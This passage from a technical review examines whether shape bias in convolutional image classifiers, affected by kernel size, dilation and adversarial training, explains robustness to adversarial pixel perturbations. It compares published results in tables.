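Other researchers have looked for shape information inside networks. This is a different quantity, because a network can represent an object's shape without using it to choose a class, a distinction that *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) draws. Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Shape or Texture*, estimated how many units in a network's last stage encode each cue. They showed the network pairs of images with the same shape but different textures, and pairs with the same texture but different shapes. A unit whose output is similar for both images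 in a same-shape pair counts towards shape. If s_k measures this similarity for cue k, summed over the N units and suitably scaled, the estimated number of units is

$$N_k = N\,\frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}} ,$$

where the sum covers shape, texture and a remainder. The formula always assigns some units to every cue, so the results are more useful for comparing networks than as literal counts.

Islam and colleagues applied the method to ResNets and to BagNets, which are versions of ResNet-50 with receptive fields of at most 33, 17 or 9 pixels. They also applied it to a ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet, a dataset Geirhos and colleagues made by redrawing every ImageNet photograph in the style of a random painting. Each network has 2,048 units in its last stage.

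| Network | Shape units | Texture units |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 9-pixel field | 276 | 841 |
| BagNet, 17-pixel field | 278 | 839 |
| BagNet, 33-pixel field | 284 | 825 |
| ResNet-50 | 349 | 692 |
| ResNet-101 | 365 | 667 |
| ResNet-152 | 371 | 661 |
| ResNet-50, trained on stylized images | 536 | 477 |

Networks with larger receptive fields have more shape units, as the explanation requires. But adding 3×3 layers has a similar effect to enlarging the field in other ways, and changing the training images has a much larger effect. The BagNets also show the effect of making the field very small, which doesn't tell us the effect of using kernels larger than 3×3.

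Lau, Po and Rehman (2023), in *Large Separable Kernel Attention*, varied kernel size directly and used the same kind of estimate. Their networks build a wide kernel from smaller ones. The 35×35 version combines a 5×5 kernel with an 11×11 kernel at dilation 3. The LKA variant uses square kernels, and the LSKA variant replaces each square kernel with a horizontal and a vertical strip. Lau and colleagues also tested how well the networks' features distinguish 47 kinds of texture.

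| Kernel size | Shape units, LKA | Shape units, LSKA | Texture units, LKA | Texture units, LSKA | Texture accuracy, LKA | Texture accuracy, LSKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 18.9% | 18.7% | 31.3% | 31.8% | 51.8% | 58.6% |
| 11 | 19.0% | 18.9% | 31.0% | 31.4% | 51.3% | 58.7% |
| 23 | 19.4% | 19.8% | 30.4% | 29.5% | 51.6% | 58.9% |
| 35 | 19.5% | 19.7% | 30.1% | 29.9% | 50.5% | 57.2% |
| 53 | – | – | – | – | 41.7% | 56.9% |

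From kernel size 7 to 35, the share of shape units rises by at most one percentage point, or about three of the 256 units, while the share of texture units falls somewhat more. Wide kernels may therefore reduce the use of texture more than they increase the use of shape, which would also raise the cue-conflict score.

The same estimate does not rise with kernel size across architectures. Lau and colleagues report 19.4% shape units for ConvNeXt-T, which has 7×7 kernels, and 19.0% for a small RepLKNet with kernels of up to 31×31. Overall, very large kernels probably raise shape bias in ordinary training, but there is little evidence of a substantial effect at the sizes tested under adversarial training.

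### Widening the view without new weights

Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026), in *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*, tried to induce shape bias in a ResNeXt-50 already trained on ImageNet. They increased the dilation of its max-pooling from 1 to 2 and retrained only the final classification layer on six small datasets. They compared it with a ResNeXt-50 from an earlier study that had been trained on ImageNet with dilation 3 in all its 3×3 convolutions.

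| Dataset | Standard | Dilated pooling | Dilated convolutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches | 54.5% | 53.6% | 57.6% |
| Silhouettes | 92.9% | 93.4% | 95.0% |
| Anime faces | 70.8% | 69.2% | 75.1% |
| Traffic signs | 84.7% | 86.4% | 85.8% |
| Textures | 46.6% | 42.9% | 46.8% |
| Dog breeds | 71.5% | 58.7% | 45.0% |

The results hardly support Sawada and colleagues' conclusion that dilated pooling shifts the network towards shape. Accuracy rose on only two of the six datasets and fell on the sketches, which have the least texture by the researchers' own measure. The 12.8-point loss on dog breeds suggests that the network lost fine detail, but a network can lose detail without relying more on shape.

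Dilated convolutions provide better evidence, with gains of 1.1 to 4.3 points on the four datasets where shape matters most. But Sawada and colleagues did not run the cue-conflict test on either version or test the networks against adversarial attacks.

### Shape in adversarially trained networks

Adversarial training raises shape bias far more clearly than wide kernels do. Chen and colleagues adversarially trained three architectures on ImageNet, using a seven-step PGD attack with an ℓ2 limit of 3, and compared them with standard versions.

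| Network | Shape bias, ordinary training | Shape bias, adversarial training | Robust accuracy after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 26.4% | 65.3% | 22.3% |
| GoogLeNet | 25.1% | 65.6% | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.2% | 70.4% | 36.1% |

Further tests suggest that the networks became better at using shape and not just worse at using texture, which alone could have produced the earlier scores. Chen and colleagues took images that both ResNet-50s classified correctly and removed one cue at a time. When they cut the images into patches and shuffled the patches, which destroys the overall shape, the standard network got 58.0% right and the adversarially trained one 34.5%. On silhouettes, which have no texture, the standard network got 4.0% right and the adversarially trained one 22.3%.

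In *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zhang and Zhu (2019) had reached a similar conclusion with ResNet-18. They tested each network on stylized versions of images it had classified correctly. On Tiny-ImageNet, accuracy on the stylized images was 7.3% after ordinary training and 18.8% after adversarial training at ε = 8/255.

Adversarial training also lowers clean accuracy, so Zhang and Zhu deliberately undertrained an ordinary network as a control. Its clean accuracy was about 60%, compared with 54% for the adversarially trained network and 72% for the fully trained ordinary one. The undertrained network still classified only 7.2% of the stylized images correctly, so lower clean accuracy alone does not make a network rely more on shape.

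### Whether shape bias causes robustness

The association between shape bias and robustness is too strong to dismiss, since adversarial training raised shape bias by about 40 points or more in three quite different architectures. Relying on shape could make a network more robust because outlines should be harder to alter than fine textures. But adversarial training could also produce shape bias and robustness separately. Chen and colleagues found that it made the filters of AlexNet and GoogLeNet much smoother, though not those of ResNet-50. A smooth filter blocks pixel-sized noise and blurs fine texture, so it could make a network both more robust and more dependent on shape even if neither effect caused the other.

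If reliance on shape causes robustness, the two should rise together as the training attack gets stronger. They do not in Zhang and Zhu's results for Tiny-ImageNet and Caltech-256, a set of photographs in 257 categories. FGSM is the single-step attack, and robust accuracy is accuracy under PGD.

| Training | Caltech-256: robust | Caltech-256: stylized | Tiny-ImageNet: robust | Tiny-ImageNet: stylized |
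|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.00% | 16.83% | 0.01% | 7.25% |
| PGD, ε = 1/255 | 1.70% | 22.07% | 0.18% | 18.31% |
| PGD, ε = 2/255 | 7.51% | 21.89% | 1.66% | 19.25% |
| PGD, ε = 4/255 | 20.10% | 21.10% | 6.87% | 20.51% |
| PGD, ε = 8/255 | 31.16% | 19.75% | 14.25% | 18.81% |
| FGSM, ε = 8/255 | 20.02% | 21.23% | 0.01% | 15.07% |

Training at ε = 1/255 already brings most or all of the improvement on stylized images but almost no robustness to the test attack. On Caltech-256, stronger PGD training then raises robust accuracy from 1.7% to 31.2%, while accuracy on stylized images falls slightly. The FGSM network on Tiny-ImageNet gets twice as many stylized images right as the ordinary network but has no robustness to PGD, probably because of catastrophic overfitting.

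These results do not completely separate the two properties. A network trained at ε = 1/255 is probably robust to changes of that size, though the test attack makes larger ones. In another test, Zhang and Zhu pushed pixel values towards black or white, which removes texture but preserves contours. Within each type of adversarial training, the networks that were more robust to PGD were also more robust to this change.

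A more direct test is to raise shape bias without adversarial training and see whether robustness also increases. In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) compared 48 ResNet-50s that differed only in their training. The one trained on Stylized-ImageNet has a shape bias of 81%, compared with 21% for the standard network. They attacked all 48 with 40-step PGD at ε = 0.5/255, a budget so small that the standard network still classified 18.4% of the images correctly.

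The most robust networks were all adversarially trained, and the network trained on stylized images was not among them. Gavrikov and Keuper found no significant correlation between shape bias and accuracy under attack across the networks without adversarial training. Stylized training could still have made its network slightly more robust, but that network was not comparably robust to Chen and colleagues' adversarially trained networks, despite having a stronger shape bias.

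Reliance on low frequencies may predict robustness better than shape bias does. Gavrikov and Keuper measured this reliance as a network's accuracy on blurred images divided by its clean accuracy. Across all 48 networks, those with a higher ratio tended to be more accurate under attack. The ratio also correlated with shape bias, at 0.66, but the network trained on stylized images had a very high shape bias and a ratio of only 0.56, lower than the standard network's 0.63. Shape bias may therefore accompany robustness largely because both tend to come with less use of fine detail.

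Gavrikov and Keuper also found that the adversarially trained networks did best under attack when their shape bias was around 50%. The weak test attack offers a simpler explanation for this than harm from too much shape bias. Among the networks trained against ℓ2 attacks, accuracy under attack peaked at 64.4% and fell to 53.6% at the largest training budget. Clean accuracy fell from 70.4% to 56.1% over the same range, so the share of clean accuracy that survived the attack rose from 91% to 96%. A stronger attack would probably move the peak towards networks with larger training budgets.

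Gavrikov and Keuper acknowledge that their study cannot determine causation. Their adversarially trained networks shared nearly all their training settings, so shape bias and attack budget tended to change together.

Experiments on ordinary image corruptions also give reason for caution about this explanation. Geirhos and colleagues found that training on stylized images made ResNet-50 more resistant to most distortions, and they attributed this to the network's shape-based representation. *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* (2021) tested this by pre-training networks on edge maps, which show only the contours of objects. Shape bias rose, but resistance to corruptions did not consistently improve. The benefit of stylized images may therefore come from their variety, with shape bias as a by-product. Corruptions are not adversarial attacks, but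 the experiment is still relevant because it changes shape bias more selectively than adversarial training does.

The claim that shape bias causes robustness is thus the weakest premise, because some networks have high shape bias but little or no robustness to the attacks in question. For the other premises, the evidence is only incomplete. Shape bias might still be one of several conditions for robustness, but then increasing it with wider kernels would not be enough to make a network robust.

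### Robust networks and human judgments

Shape bias is an appealing explanation partly because people recognise objects mainly by shape and are hard to fool with small pixel changes. A network that relies on shape might be robust because it processes images more like people do. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* tested the related assumption that robust networks classify images as people do.

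The researchers took four adversarially trained ImageNet networks: ResNet-101, ConvNeXt-L, ViT-B and Swin-L. For each pair, they searched the outputs of an image generator for pictures that the two networks confidently assigned to different classes, such as a lion and a race car. This produced 1,008 images. Sixty people then chose between the two classes, with ten people judging each image.

On images designed to make two networks disagree, each of the four networks matched individual people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time. The majority choice of the other participants matched an individual's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The networks had to average 50%, because every human choice agreed with exactly one network in the pair, so only the differences between networks are informative. None of the four did clearly better than the others. ConvNeXt-L, which has 7×7 kernels, scored 50.8%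 and ResNet-101 scored 51.3%, although ConvNeXt-L had much higher robust accuracy under AutoAttack (60.1% versus 42.2%).

A second comparison avoids this constraint by testing 17 other robust networks that played no part in creating the images. On average, these networks agreed with a participant 67.3% of the time, while two participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The researchers found no significant relationship between a network's robust accuracy and its agreement with people.

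Robustness to small pixel changes evidently does not require a network to classify images as humans do, which weakens the analogy with human vision. However, the study did not measure shape bias, so it does not directly test whether relying on shape makes a network robust. Its images were also far from typical photographs.

### What wide kernels could add

Even if shape bias did cause robustness, wide kernels would help in this way only if they raised shape bias beyond the large increase that adversarial training already brings. AlexNet, which has 11×11 kernels in its first layer, allows a rough check. After adversarial training, its shape bias was 65.3%, slightly below GoogLeNet's and five points below that of ResNet-50, which has 3×3 kernels in its blocks. This comparison shows no sign that large kernels add shape bias, but AlexNet is also much shallower, and only its first layer has such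 large kernels.

Adversarial training left the shape bias of all three networks far below the human score of 95.9%, so wider kernels might raise it further. If they did, and if shape bias caused robustness, wider kernels should improve robust accuracy at an equal budget. They did not in *RobArch*, and they added almost nothing to the adversarially trained ResNet-20s in the padding experiments. Neither study measured shape bias, so the wider kernels may have failed to raise it, or may have raised it without improving robustness.

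None of the studies discussed here measures both shape bias and robust accuracy while varying only kernel size under adversarial training. Running the cue-conflict test on adversarially trained ConvNeXts with different depthwise kernel sizes would fill this gap, with little extra work once the networks were trained. The test would need to report the counts of shape and texture answers separately, because a higher shape-bias score could simply mean that the network had become worse at using texture.
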